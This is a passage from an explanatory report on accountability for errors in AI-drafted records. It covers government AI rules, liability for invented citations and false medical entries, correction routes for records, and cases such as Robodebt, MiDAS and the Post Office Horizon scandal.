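American federal agencies follow a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office. The memo classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them. People affected must have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

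Under the previous memo, agencies also had to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. The current memo's minimum practices include no such general duty, and the current memo doesn't bind the state agencies that run SNAP.

| Rule | What brings a system within it | Likely treatment of a summary that an official reads with the source |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law after SCHUFA | An automated output on which the decision-maker draws strongly | Probably outside |
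| UK data protection law | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Outside, unless the human part is a formality |
| EU AI Act | A listed use that doesn't qualify for the exemption | Disputed |
| US federal memo | An output that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Probably outside |

All four rules depend partly on how officials use the system in practice, and the agency holds most of the evidence about that. The Home Office logs the questions caseworkers put to its policy tool and can audit them, according to another of Norris's answers in Parallel Parliament. A record of how long a caseworker had the interview transcript open would be more useful for judging whether the human involvement was meaningful.

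### Registers and impact assessments

People outside an agency can examine a system only if they know it exists. British government departments are supposed to describe tools that significantly influence decisions about the public in a central register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Neither asylum tool was listed there in October 2026, according to Open Rights Group. In December 2025, the Home Office had refused to answer a request asking whether it would add them, saying the request as a whole was too burdensome.

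The department carried out data protection and equality assessments for the pilots but declined to publish them. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) argues that without a published equality assessment, the department can't show that it met its duty to consider the effects on different groups. A department can fulfil that duty without publishing its assessment, though publication would make compliance easier to check. Open Rights Group has since obtained redacted versions of the data protection assessments.

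Alsherif and Deen also report that the Home Office confirmed it hadn't followed the government's own AI Playbook, which tells departments to be open about their use of AI and provide ways to challenge it. The Playbook isn't a statute, and even the barristers doubt that public bodies have a general legal duty to follow it, but they expect judges to use it as evidence of what a reasonable department would do.

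### Notice, access, reasons or a hearing?

On its own, a notice that AI helped with her case would do little for the asylum applicant. She couldn't tell from it that the summary had omitted the questions about her brother's party, and she probably couldn't opt out. Open Rights Group says the Home Office uses the tools in every asylum decision. If so, every applicant would receive the same notice, and many would reasonably ignore it.

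Notice can still help people act together. A lawyer with 50 clients from the same country could ask for all their summaries and find that the tool often leaves out a particular kind of political activity, but the lawyer would first have to know that the summaries exist. If the Home Office later found a serious fault, it would also need a record of which claims the tool had affected.

Seeing the summary before the decision would help the applicant much more. She could read two pages with an interpreter and point out the missing questions while the caseworker still had time to consider them. She would also need the transcript to identify the passage. Sharing summaries takes time, and some applicants would use the chance to add new claims. The Home Office could limit applicants to correcting the summary and set a short deadline.

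Reasons come later but can reveal what the official overlooked. If the refusal letter describes her arrest as an ordinary criminal matter and doesn't mention politics, her lawyer can see that nobody assessed the political claim. A vague letter that calls her account "not credible" wouldn't reveal this, nor would one that mentions her political claim in a standard paragraph and then dismisses it.

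At a hearing, she can describe the questioning herself, and the judge can ask about anything unclear. A hearing is the best safeguard against an unnoticed omission, because she doesn't have to know what the summary left out. It's also the most expensive option and usually the slowest. For this error, access to the summary offers the best combination of speed and cost, with an appeal if the caseworker ignores the correction.

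### Can AI make reasons clearer?

Many of the reasons officials give for their decisions are already poor. Caputo describes denial letters that cite obscure rules without telling people why they lost or what evidence might change the result. He argues that language models could write individual explanations cheaply. A letter refusing someone disability benefits could say that her medical evidence didn't rule out desk work, name the jobs an expert thought she could do and explain what further evidence she would need.

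Caputo connects this to Mathews because a specific explanation helps people find mistakes and focus their appeals on real disagreements. The same software could explain deadlines and procedures to people without lawyers, although it would have to avoid giving legal advice. If AI cut the time needed to write the detailed letter about the $3,900 income from five minutes to one, an agency would have little reason to send the vague version.

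A model asked to explain a refusal can use the file to write a convincing letter, even if the official refused for a different reason. Caputo recognises this risk and wants safeguards against explanations designed to discourage appeals. He adds that officials can also write misleading reasons, and that outsiders can't easily check what an official was thinking.

As a precaution, the official could record her findings and the evidence for each before the model writes anything. The model would then put those findings into plain language, and she would check that it hadn't added any. This wouldn't correct findings based on a faulty summary, but it would at least let the applicant see them.

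Caputo also proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their systems properly. An audit could reveal a fault that affects thousands of people, most of whom would never appeal. But an applicant would still need to see her own summary, because an audit wouldn't show whether it was accurate.

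### Waiting to be heard

A hearing is much less useful if it comes too late. In 2025, asylum appeals in the UK took nearly 50 weeks on average, according to EIN. The government proposed a 24-week target for some appeals, including those from people receiving accommodation support. An applicant who saw a faulty summary before the decision could correct it in an afternoon, but she might wait most of a year to correct it on appeal.

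Delay can also prevent someone from getting a decision on the merits. In Holmes v. Knodell, a federal judge considered Missouri's telephone line for SNAP applicants, who had to complete an interview by phone. Some called ten to twenty times without getting through, and callers gave up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of all denials were for procedural failures such as a missed interview. The judge held that the state had violated due process, which Daw and colleagues believe was the first such ruling about a call centre.

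These applicants lost because the state required them to speak to someone and then didn't provide enough people to answer, not because an AI system had misjudged them. The state had 200 to 300 staff for all its calls and interviews, but estimated that it needed more than 400 for interviews alone to meet the usual commercial standard.

Daw and colleagues show why such a queue can grow quickly. People who need food generally call again after hanging up, but a standard staffing formula assumes they won't. Suppose 1,000 people call for the first time each day, 32% of all calls end with the caller giving up, and everyone who gives up redials. The line then receives about 1,470 calls a day (1,000 ÷ 0.68). The extra calls lengthen the wait, so more people hang up.

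Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which letting applicants call for an interview when it suited them raised approvals by 6%. Missouri also let applicants choose when to call, but too few staff answered.

AI could shorten these queues by answering simple questions or reducing the time staff spend on each case. It could also lengthen them by prompting more requests for further documents, which lead to more calls. If an AI system wrongly flags a payslip and the caseworker asks for proof, the applicant may have to call the same overloaded line to explain the mistake.

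## Who answers for an error

At least four parties contribute to an AI-drafted record: the person who signs it, the employer or agency that chose the system, the vendor that sold it and the developer of the underlying model. The table shows who usually answers in the United States when an AI scribe invents an aspirin allergy, a lawyer's brief cites a judgment that doesn't exist, or a benefits system records a mother's income as twice the real amount.

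| | False allergy in a note | Invented case in a brief | Wrong income in a benefits file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Liable if carelessness caused injury | Faces court sanctions and perhaps a claim from the client | Rarely liable in person |
| Employer or agency | Usually pays for an employed doctor's negligence | Normally shares a Rule 11 sanction | Must correct the decision but is often immune from damages |
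| Vendor | May face a negligence or product claim | Answers to the lawyer under its contract, if at all | Answers mainly to the agency |
| Model developer | Harder to reach than the vendor | Protected in practice by warnings to check the output | Rarely has any duty to the applicant |

### Lawyers and invented cases

In federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer or a self-represented litigant to sign almost every filing. By filing it, the signer certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as she knows, her legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and her factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. A lawyer who cites a case that a chatbot invented, without looking it up, hasn't made a reasonable inquiry, even if she sincerely trusted the chatbot and the citation did no harm.

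An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the filing. A judge can also act alone by ordering the signer to explain herself, although some appeals courts then require a finding of bad faith rather than carelessness. The penalty may be no harsher than deterrence requires. It can be a reprimand, training, a fine or, if the opponent asked for sanctions, payment of the opponent's legal fees. Judges can also use their general powers to remove a lawyer from a case or report her to the body that licenses her.

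In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. Two years later, in Johnson v. Dunn, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines weren't deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction their firm, which had taken precautions against AI errors.

Most US states have a rule similar to Rule 11. English judges can make a lawyer pay the costs that her improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused. In the Ayinde housing case, the barrister and the law centre that instructed her had to pay £2,000 each.

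These penalties don't compensate the client. To win a malpractice claim, she has to prove that her lawyer was careless and that the carelessness probably made her result worse, so she recovers nothing if she would have lost anyway. People harmed by an invented case in a judge's order have even less recourse, because American judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings. The Mississippi restraining order led to a Senate inquiry, and Judge Wingate had to give up the case because of it, but nobody harmed by the order could have sued him for damages.

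### Who the lawyers are

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which an opponent or the court attributed errors in a lawyer's filing to AI. Solo practices made up 50.4% of the firms and offices involved, and firms of two to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

Small firms aren't necessarily more careless than large ones. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for many of the cases even if every firm made mistakes at the same rate. Larger firms may also have more staff to catch a false citation before filing. The sample still includes two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

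The AI tool is identified in only 34 of the cases. ChatGPT appears in 18, but six involve Westlaw's AI products and three involve Lexis's, both sold specifically for legal research.

### Doctors and false allergies

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to prove four things: the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it, thereby caused an injury, and left her with a loss the law recognises. Unutzer explains in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* that courts already treat competent record-keeping as part of a doctor's duty. Medicare rules require the person responsible for the patient's care to review and sign each entry, so that person remains responsible even when a scribe writes it.

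To hold the doctor who signed liable, the patient still has to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the false allergy. Most physicians in Biro's simulation handled each error inadequately, so a defence lawyer could argue that missing one was ordinary conduct. Courts sometimes reject that argument and find a whole profession's usual practice careless.

Causation can be even harder to prove. Suppose a hospital withholds aspirin from a man having a heart attack because of the false allergy, and he dies. In ISIS-2, a large 1988 trial, 11.8% of patients who did not receive aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 9.4% of those who did. By those figures, aspirin would have prevented about 20% of the deaths among patients who went without it (2.4 ÷ 11.8). Treatment has changed since, but on these figures the man would probably have died anyway. His family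 would lose in a court that requires proof that the error more likely than not caused his death. Some American states instead allow a claim for the lost chance of survival, which might bring the family a fifth of the full damages.

If the family wins, an insurer or the doctor's employer usually pays, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. A hospital can also be liable for its own conduct, such as ignoring complaints that the scribe was adding false allergies to records.

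### Are scribes medical devices?

A regulator could catch a faulty AI scribe before any patient has to sue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but it has indicated that clinical documentation software is administrative support, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm adds that it remains unclear how the agency views the full range of documentation tools.

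FDA (2026) describes a borderline product that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against it if the recommendation relies on accepted sources and a professional reviews, revises and finalises the draft. If the software also analyses the scan, it remains a device under FDA oversight.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses a similar test. MHRA (2026) confirmed in July that a scribe is outside device regulation if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A product that supports diagnosis or treatment is a device, and so is an agent that places orders without a clinician's review.

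Medical device status matters for accountability because it gives the manufacturer continuing duties. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* lists registration, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents to the regulator. The maker of a documentation-only scribe has no such duties under device law, although a made-up allergy in its notes could be just as dangerous.

Suppliers no longer need to register in Class I, the lowest-risk class of device, to join the NHS's list of scribe suppliers. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians argues that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and NHS trusts. It also objects that two similar products could face different rules because their makers describe them differently. The trade association techUK defends the change in *Ambient voice technology regulation*, arguing that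 most scribes are administrative tools and that the old requirement was a cautious interim measure. Trusts can still make device registration a condition of purchase.

The old requirement had limited reach. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 scribes on the market, nine of which claimed Class I status. The researchers could confirm only six of those on the MHRA's register. Some of the others weren't available in the UK, but the figures suggest that the change removed a protection few products had.

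### Vendors and their contracts

A patient can sue the vendor of an AI scribe without having bought anything from it. In a negligence claim, she has to prove that the company didn't take reasonable care in designing or testing the product and that this caused her injury. In a product liability claim, she has to prove a defect, and American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. The vendor would probably reply that it sold a drafting tool and the doctor failed to check the draft. The model's developer could add that it didn't design the scribe. The patient's best answer to the vendor is that it should expect doctors to miss errors, since research shows they often do.

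The vendor's contract with the hospital can determine who finally pays, though it can't remove the patient's right to sue. Suppose she wins $1 million from the hospital. If the vendor has promised to cover losses from faulty notes, the hospital can recover the money from the vendor. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, say $50,000, the hospital bears at least $950,000. A clause that makes doctors responsible for reviewing every note can also help the vendor defend itself. These contracts are usually private, so outsiders can't tell which terms are typical.

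### Agencies and wrong income figures

At a hearing, the mother whose income the system recorded at twice the real amount only has to show that the figure is wrong, not that anyone was careless. Getting compensation for the weeks she went without food money is much harder.

American states are largely immune from damages claims in federal court. In Edelman v. Jordan (1974), the Supreme Court held that a federal judge could order Illinois to process welfare applications on time in future but couldn't make the state pay benefits it had wrongly withheld. A claimant would have to recover missing benefits through the state's own procedures. Caseworkers are also hard to sue, because officials are generally immune unless they violate a clearly established right, and carelessly misreading a payslip doesn't usually violate the federal constitution.

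State law can offer further remedies. In Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people wrongly accused of fraud through the state's automated system to seek damages under the state constitution, and Michigan later agreed to pay $20 million. The system predated today's language models, but the case shows that a court can hold an agency responsible for an automated process without finding a caseworker at fault.

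In England, a person affected by a government agency's decision can seek judicial review, normally within three months. A judge can cancel an unlawful decision and make the agency decide again, but unlawfulness alone doesn't entitle the person to damages.

A private contractor doesn't automatically share the state's immunity. But its contractual duties are to the agency, and negligence law rarely compensates people outside the contract for purely financial losses such as lost benefits. The agency can demand repairs or refunds if the contract allows it. A contract that rewarded only a lower SNAP error rate would give the vendor no financial reason to find eligible families whom the state had turned away.

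### The lawsuits over AI scribes

Patients have sued several American health systems over AI scribes, but the known cases are about consent. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer quoted in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026), points out that having no public malpractice cases tied to scribes "doesn't mean there are zero".

Jose Saucedo, a patient, sued Sharp HealthCare, in San Diego, in November 2025. He says a clinic used Abridge's scribe to record his July appointment without his consent, and that he found out by reading his notes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. The complaint also alleges that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded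 exam room conversations without patient consent*). That would be a false entry in a medical record, but the harm Saucedo claims is to his privacy rather than his treatment.

Patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare filed a similar case on 8 April 2026, according to TechTarget. National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room* describes a proposed class action against Allegheny Health Network. The complaint accepts that patients knew about the tool but alleges that they didn't know Abridge would receive their conversations and could keep them for commercial purposes.

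A mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital on 20 November 2026, alleging that Abridge used recordings of children's visits to improve its models. Her claims cover wiretapping, confidentiality, privacy and breach of an implied contract, according to National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI*. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that the case has class-action status, but the National Law Review calls it a putative class action, which is more likely so soon after filing.

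Consent claims are easier to bring than claims over errors in a note because the patient may not need to prove physical injury. The Sharp complaint cites a law that allows $5,000 per violation, ArcaMax reports, so 10,000 unlawful recordings could in theory cost $50 million. A patient harmed by a false allergy entry would have to prove the injury and its cause, and may never learn that a scribe wrote the note. The same consent arguments now appear in cases about workplace note-taking apps and restaurant phone systems, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so consent claims are poor evidence about the accuracy of clinical notes.

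### Is it fair to hold the signer responsible?

Supporters of sign-off argue that it makes clear who is responsible. An injured person knows whom to pursue, and the signer has a reason to check the draft instead of blaming the software. Pfefferkorn writes that a lawyer must be able to stand behind every word of a brief she signs.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes people who are blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Blaming them protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had no direct reading of a crucial water level, and managers had neglected recurring faults. Early news coverage nevertheless blamed human error.

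The rules on documentation scribes can place blame on the user, much as Elish describes with aircraft autopilots. An autopilot can meet its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although research shows that people handle sudden takeovers badly. If the pilot then fails, the accident looks like human error. Similarly, a scribe falls outside device regulation on the assumption that a clinician will check its output, so an error the clinician misses looks like the clinician's failure.

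She writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and she doesn't claim that every automated system has this effect. In the 1980s, patients sued the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation machine after its faulty software gave them massive overdoses. The operators couldn't see the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public.

The evidence on review supports sign-off most strongly as a check against invented cases. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and can refuse to file the brief until she has. The threat of punishment still hasn't stopped lawyers from filing briefs that cite invented cases. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample were involved in more than one case, and one was involved in four within 30 days. We can't tell from these figures how many other lawyers now check their citations because they fear sanctions.

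Elish's argument is stronger for an official who never met the person in the file. The Los Angeles caseworkers couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from a poor one, and penalties wouldn't have given them that ability. Court staff with four minutes for a 55-page file didn't choose that limit. A doctor is between the lawyer and the official, because she was at the appointment but may remember it poorly.

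Holding only the signer responsible can also be inefficient. Suppose an update to an AI scribe inserts a false allergy into one in 1,000 notes, and doctors write a million notes with it. Checking each note for another 30 seconds would take more than 8,300 hours and still miss some errors, whereas the vendor might fix the fault in 200 hours. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid harm at the lowest cost. Here that is the vendor, though it is usually the lawyer when a filing contains an invented citation.

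### Shared liability, reporting and tracing

Shared liability would let an injured person recover from more than one party and let a court divide the cost by fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves in this direction for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and a judge can presume a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The directive covers physical and psychological injury, property damage and lost data, so it could help the aspirin patient. It would not help the mother or the lawyer's client, because it doesn't cover missing benefits or a lost lawsuit. Shared liability could also weaken the signer's reason to check, so she should still pay when she overlooks an error she could easily have found.

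Mandatory incident reporting would help people who can't sue. A regulator with reports from 200 clinics could recognise a product fault that a single clinic, finding one false allergy entry, may treat as a fluke. According to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, about 5,000 Ontario physicians use AI scribes, and officials there say they have no reports of patient harm linked to the tools. That is weak reassurance if nobody has to report harm or find out whether a scribe contributed to it.

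In Britain, a national commission on AI in healthcare made 44 recommendations in September 2026, and all have since been accepted, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The law firm expects more monitoring of products after they enter use. Whether this helps with AI scribes depends on whether the new duties cover products that only produce documentation. Even with a duty to report errors, those that nobody notices will go unreported.

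*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way to trace an AI system's part in harm without treating it as a legal person. A court would examine what goals the system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. It would then map how the system, developers, companies and users contributed to the harm, and divide responsibility among the people and companies. For the false allergy, the map might include an inaudible answer on the recording, a model that filled the gap, a vendor that didn't mark missing audio, a hospital that allowed two minutes for review and the doctor who signed.

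This would help a court look beyond the signature, but none of the paper's five case studies concerns clinical notes, court filings or benefits. Mukherjee and Chang mainly worry that an AI system's independence will hide the people responsible, whereas with a signed record the signer is easy to find but the others responsible are harder to reach. A map also can't show whether the vendor's share should be 20% or 60%, and it depends on surviving evidence. If the vendor has deleted the recording and the hospital has kept only the final note, a court may be unable to tell whether the model invented the allergy or the doctor typed it.

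## Correcting an error after it has entered the record

A patient with numb feet sees her doctor, who asks how much she drinks. Her answer is inaudible on the recording. Heavy drinking can damage the nerves in the feet, so many notes about numb feet mention it, and the AI scribe's draft lists alcohol use disorder among her diagnoses. The doctor signs the note without noticing the error, and the diagnosis enters her medical record even though nobody at the appointment thought she had a drinking problem.

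### How one false diagnosis spreads

The clinic refers the patient to a neurologist, and the referral letter repeats the diagnosis. The billing office puts the diagnosis code on the insurance claim. When she can no longer stand at work, she applies for disability benefits, and the clinic sends her records to the agency.

Each copy can harm her in a different way. The neurologist may blame alcohol for the numbness and order fewer tests. The disability agency could refuse her claim even if it accepts that she can't work, because American disability programmes don't pay people who would no longer be disabled if they stopped drinking.

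The recipients then write documents of their own. Suppose the neurologist sends a report to another specialist, the insurer compiles a health profile and the agency's medical consultant writes an assessment. If all three mention the diagnosis, seven documents now contain the error.

| | Wrong at first | After the clinic corrects its note | After the direct recipients correct their copies |
|---|---|---|---|
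| Clinic's note | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Referral, claim and disability application | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Documents based on those copies | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Passing the correction on helps, but it can get lost at each step. Suppose each direct recipient has an 80% chance of correcting its copy and passing the correction on, and the holder of the next document then has an 80% chance of correcting that. The chance of fixing both documents in one chain is 64%, and the chance of fixing all three chains is about 26%.

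The neurologist's report may be the hardest to correct, because it looks like a second opinion. A disability examiner who finds the diagnosis in two doctors' records could reasonably assume that each doctor reached it independently.

### Copied text in medical records

Doctors were copying errors from one note to the next long before AI scribes. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) examined notes from an intensive care unit at one American teaching hospital. Copied text made up 42% of residents' notes in 2017 and 56% in 2022. One reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 of the 2022 notes with orders, test results and medication records, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%). One note included the line "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had undergone two scans in the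 past 24 hours.

In 46% of the sample, the resident had copied text from another author's notes, and in 10% the whole physical examination was copied from someone else's note. A later reader would assume that the resident had examined the patient that day.

The 86% figure needs some caution because most of the errors (61%) were omissions, and the reviewer could not see the typed or templated text. A drug missing from the copied passage may have appeared elsewhere in the note. Only outdated statements, 11% of the errors, became more common as the share of copied text rose, and that link was weak. The study is better evidence that copied passages contain many errors than that copying caused them all.

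Interviews help explain why the errors persist. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians said they sometimes forgot to update what they had copied, especially when busy. In *Optimizing clinical documentation in virtual hospitals*, a nurse describes recording a phone call in the patient's record and telling her manager, then remembering that she also had to add it to a spreadsheet. Staff who have to enter a correction in three places can forget one in the same way.

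AI scribes might reduce this kind of copying because they draft each note from a new conversation. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less copied-forward text in AI-assisted notes across a network of emergency departments, though the study didn't measure the notes' accuracy.

Tools that summarise a patient's chart could have the opposite effect. A summary of our patient's chart would probably mention her alcohol use disorder, perhaps in new words such as "history of problem drinking". The hospital's software can label text that a doctor copied and pasted, which is how Grattan and colleagues found the copied text. A paraphrase would be much harder to trace back to the original mistake.

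### Four ways to get a correction

The patient's options depend on who holds the record. The table covers the main US health privacy law (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA), European and British data protection law, the rules for US federal civil courts, and appeals over SNAP food aid.

| Route | Who has to notice | Proof needed | Time | Are later readers told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
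| HIPAA amendment | Usually the patient | A reason for the change, strong enough to persuade the clinic that its record is wrong | 60 days, or 90 if the clinic explains the delay | The clinic links the correction to the entry and must try to tell people who may rely on the error |
| European or UK rectification | Usually the person, although the organisation must also keep its data accurate | Relevant evidence that the data is wrong | One month, or up to three for a complex request | The organisation must tell each recipient unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
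| Motion in a US federal civil case | Usually a party, although a judge can correct a clerical slip unprompted | A visible slip, or grounds such as new evidence or fraud | No fixed limit for slips; at most a year for mistake, new evidence or fraud | The docket shows the correction, but nobody has to trace copies |
| SNAP hearing | The household | Evidence that the agency's figure or decision is wrong | Request within 90 days, decision within 60 days of the request | The household and the agency learn the result, but other holders of the figure may not |

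All four routes depend heavily on the affected person. Grattan and colleagues cite research in which up to a quarter of patients found errors in their records. Patients can therefore help catch errors, but only if they read their notes. Our patient may first learn of the diagnosis from the letter refusing her disability claim.

Under HIPAA, the clinic can reject her request if it considers the record accurate and complete. If the doctor no longer remembers the appointment, he may trust his signed note more than her account. If the clinic rejects the request, she can file a statement of disagreement, which the clinic must attach whenever it discloses the disputed entry, so readers would at least know that she denies the diagnosis.

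Even a successful request for correction usually leaves the original words in the chart. Hospitals have good reason to keep them, since an investigator may later need to know what the neurologist read before choosing a treatment. But a hurried reader or a summarising program may pick up the old entry and miss the correction.

HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but not the Social Security Administration, which runs the federal disability programmes. An insurer that receives notice of the amendment must correct its own records too, but the patient would need to send the corrected note to the agency herself. If the agency has already refused her claim, she generally has 60 days to appeal at each stage, and waiting for a hearing can take many months.

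European and British law gives her stronger rights over copies. She can ask an organisation to limit its use of disputed data while it checks their accuracy, and to tell her who received the data. In March 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a refugee's request to correct their gender in Hungary's asylum register. It held that the authorities could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but couldn't require proof of surgery. An agency therefore can't make correction impractical by demanding whatever proof it likes.

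Medical opinions are harder to correct. The UK's data protection regulator advises that a mistaken diagnosis may have to stay in the record alongside the later finding, because it accurately shows what the doctor thought at the time. This makes sense for a doctor's honest mistake, but an AI-invented diagnosis is different because the doctor never thought the patient had the condition, even though the doctor's signature suggests otherwise.

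Courts can easily fix clerical errors such as a wrong date or a misspelled name. To correct an error such as an invented witness, a party would normally have to ask the judge within 28 days to amend the judgment, seek relief on one of the narrower grounds in the table, or appeal. A court can also make a correction harder to follow by removing the faulty version from the docket, as happened when the court replaced its order in the Mississippi schools case.

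A benefits appeal can correct a decision without correcting the data that caused it. Suppose the mother whose income the system doubled proves the real figure at a SNAP hearing, and the agency restores her benefit. If the misread figure remains in another database, the next eligibility check may import it again, and she would have to prove her income a second time.

### Deleting the recording

The easiest way to settle what happened at an appointment is to play the recording. In their audit of three AI scribes, Fox and colleagues gave reviewers the full transcript with every note, so a reviewer could search it for a disputed diagnosis. A patient disputing a note without the recording has to prove that something was never said, often to the person who signed the note.

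There are good reasons to delete recordings anyway. A patient may talk about an affair, a relative's illness or a crime, none of which belongs in the note. Stolen recordings would do far more harm than stolen summaries, and vendors could be tempted to train their products on the recordings they keep. Data protection law in Europe and the UK also requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need.

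In American and British healthcare, how long a scribe system keeps the audio depends on the product, the contract and the hospital's settings. Some products delete it as soon as they have a transcript, while others keep it for days or weeks.

A short retention period can leave people without the evidence they need to correct a record. If a clinic deletes recordings after 30 days and a patient first reads her note on day 40, she can still request an amendment, but the best evidence is gone. Even if she asks sooner, the recording could be deleted during the 60 days the clinic has to respond, unless someone preserves it. British and European law lets people ask an organisation to keep data they need for a legal claim, but they have to ask before the data is deleted.

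Keeping the transcript and deleting the audio is a partial solution. A transcript would show that the patient never mentioned a drinking problem, and it is less intrusive than a recording of her voice. But if the software transcribed "I do drink every day" when she said "I don't", the transcript repeats the error and only the audio can correct it.

A hospital could instead keep both until the patient has had a reasonable chance to read the note, perhaps 90 days, and postpone deletion if she disputes anything. It would need to strictly limit who can listen and ban other uses. This would help patients who check their notes soon after the visit, but not someone who discovers the error two years later in a disability file.

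### Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon

Three public-sector computer systems show what can happen when an institution treats a false figure as true and leaves the affected person to disprove it. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules to people's income, and Horizon was accounting software with bugs. None of them used a language model.

From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual tax records. If someone couldn't supply details of their pay, the system spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for six months with no earnings. The system would treat her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, or A$13,000 over the six months she was on benefits, and the agency could demand money back.

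Recipients had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the number of people affected at about 433,000. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney had ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt, but the government didn't appeal and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. His rulings corrected individual debts while the system kept producing others. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when Deanna Amato was challenging her debt in the Federal Court, and conceded that her debt was unlawful.

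Michigan introduced its MiDAS unemployment system in 2013 and used it to accuse more than 40,000 people of misrepresentation in about two years. According to States Newsroom, the system treated even minor data discrepancies as fraud and, like Robodebt, averaged income instead of checking individual pay periods. People had ten days to respond, and the agency demanded roughly five times the benefits it had paid. They could get a person to look at their case only by appealing.

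A later review of 22,000 cases marked as fraud found that 93% involved no fraud, which means about 20,500 false accusations in the reviewed cases alone. In 2015, after claimants' lawyers had begun to challenge the system in federal court, the agency stopped letting it decide fraud cases by itself, but repayment took years longer.

The UK Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon software for its branch accounts from 1999. The software could show that money was missing when it wasn't, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible for the shortfall. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. Some counts are nearer 700 because they include only the Post Office's own prosecutions.

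A subpostmaster could count the cash in the till but couldn't inspect the software that calculated how much should be there. It took a High Court case by 555 subpostmasters to establish, in 2019, that bugs in the software could cause shortfalls. Lord Beamish, who had long campaigned for them, told Parliament that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million defending its position (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In May 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning most of the subpostmasters' convictions.

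The 2024 law hasn't corrected every related case. The benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and its slow review of those cases was still unfinished in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The law also excludes convictions based on Capture, an earlier Post Office program, which have to go through the appeal courts one at a time, according to Computer Weekly's *Court of Appeal rejects Post Office Capture case delay request*.

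One Capture case shows why an affected person may not notice a computer error. Stephen Marston started using the program in 1996 and soon had unexplained shortfalls of £5,000 to £10,000. He thought the software was reliable, so he blamed himself, spent about £23,000 of his savings and inflated the cash figures in his reports to make the accounts balance. He then pleaded guilty, hoping to avoid prison. The CCRC, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent his case to the Court of Appeal. At that point, it was still reviewing 25 of the 37 applications it had received about convictions from before Horizon.

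The clearest lesson for AI-drafted records is that a correction process works badly when it puts the burden of proof on the affected person but the institution holds the evidence. It works even worse when that person believes the machine is right. Another lesson, from Carney's rulings, is that correcting one person's record should prompt a search for other records with the same fault.

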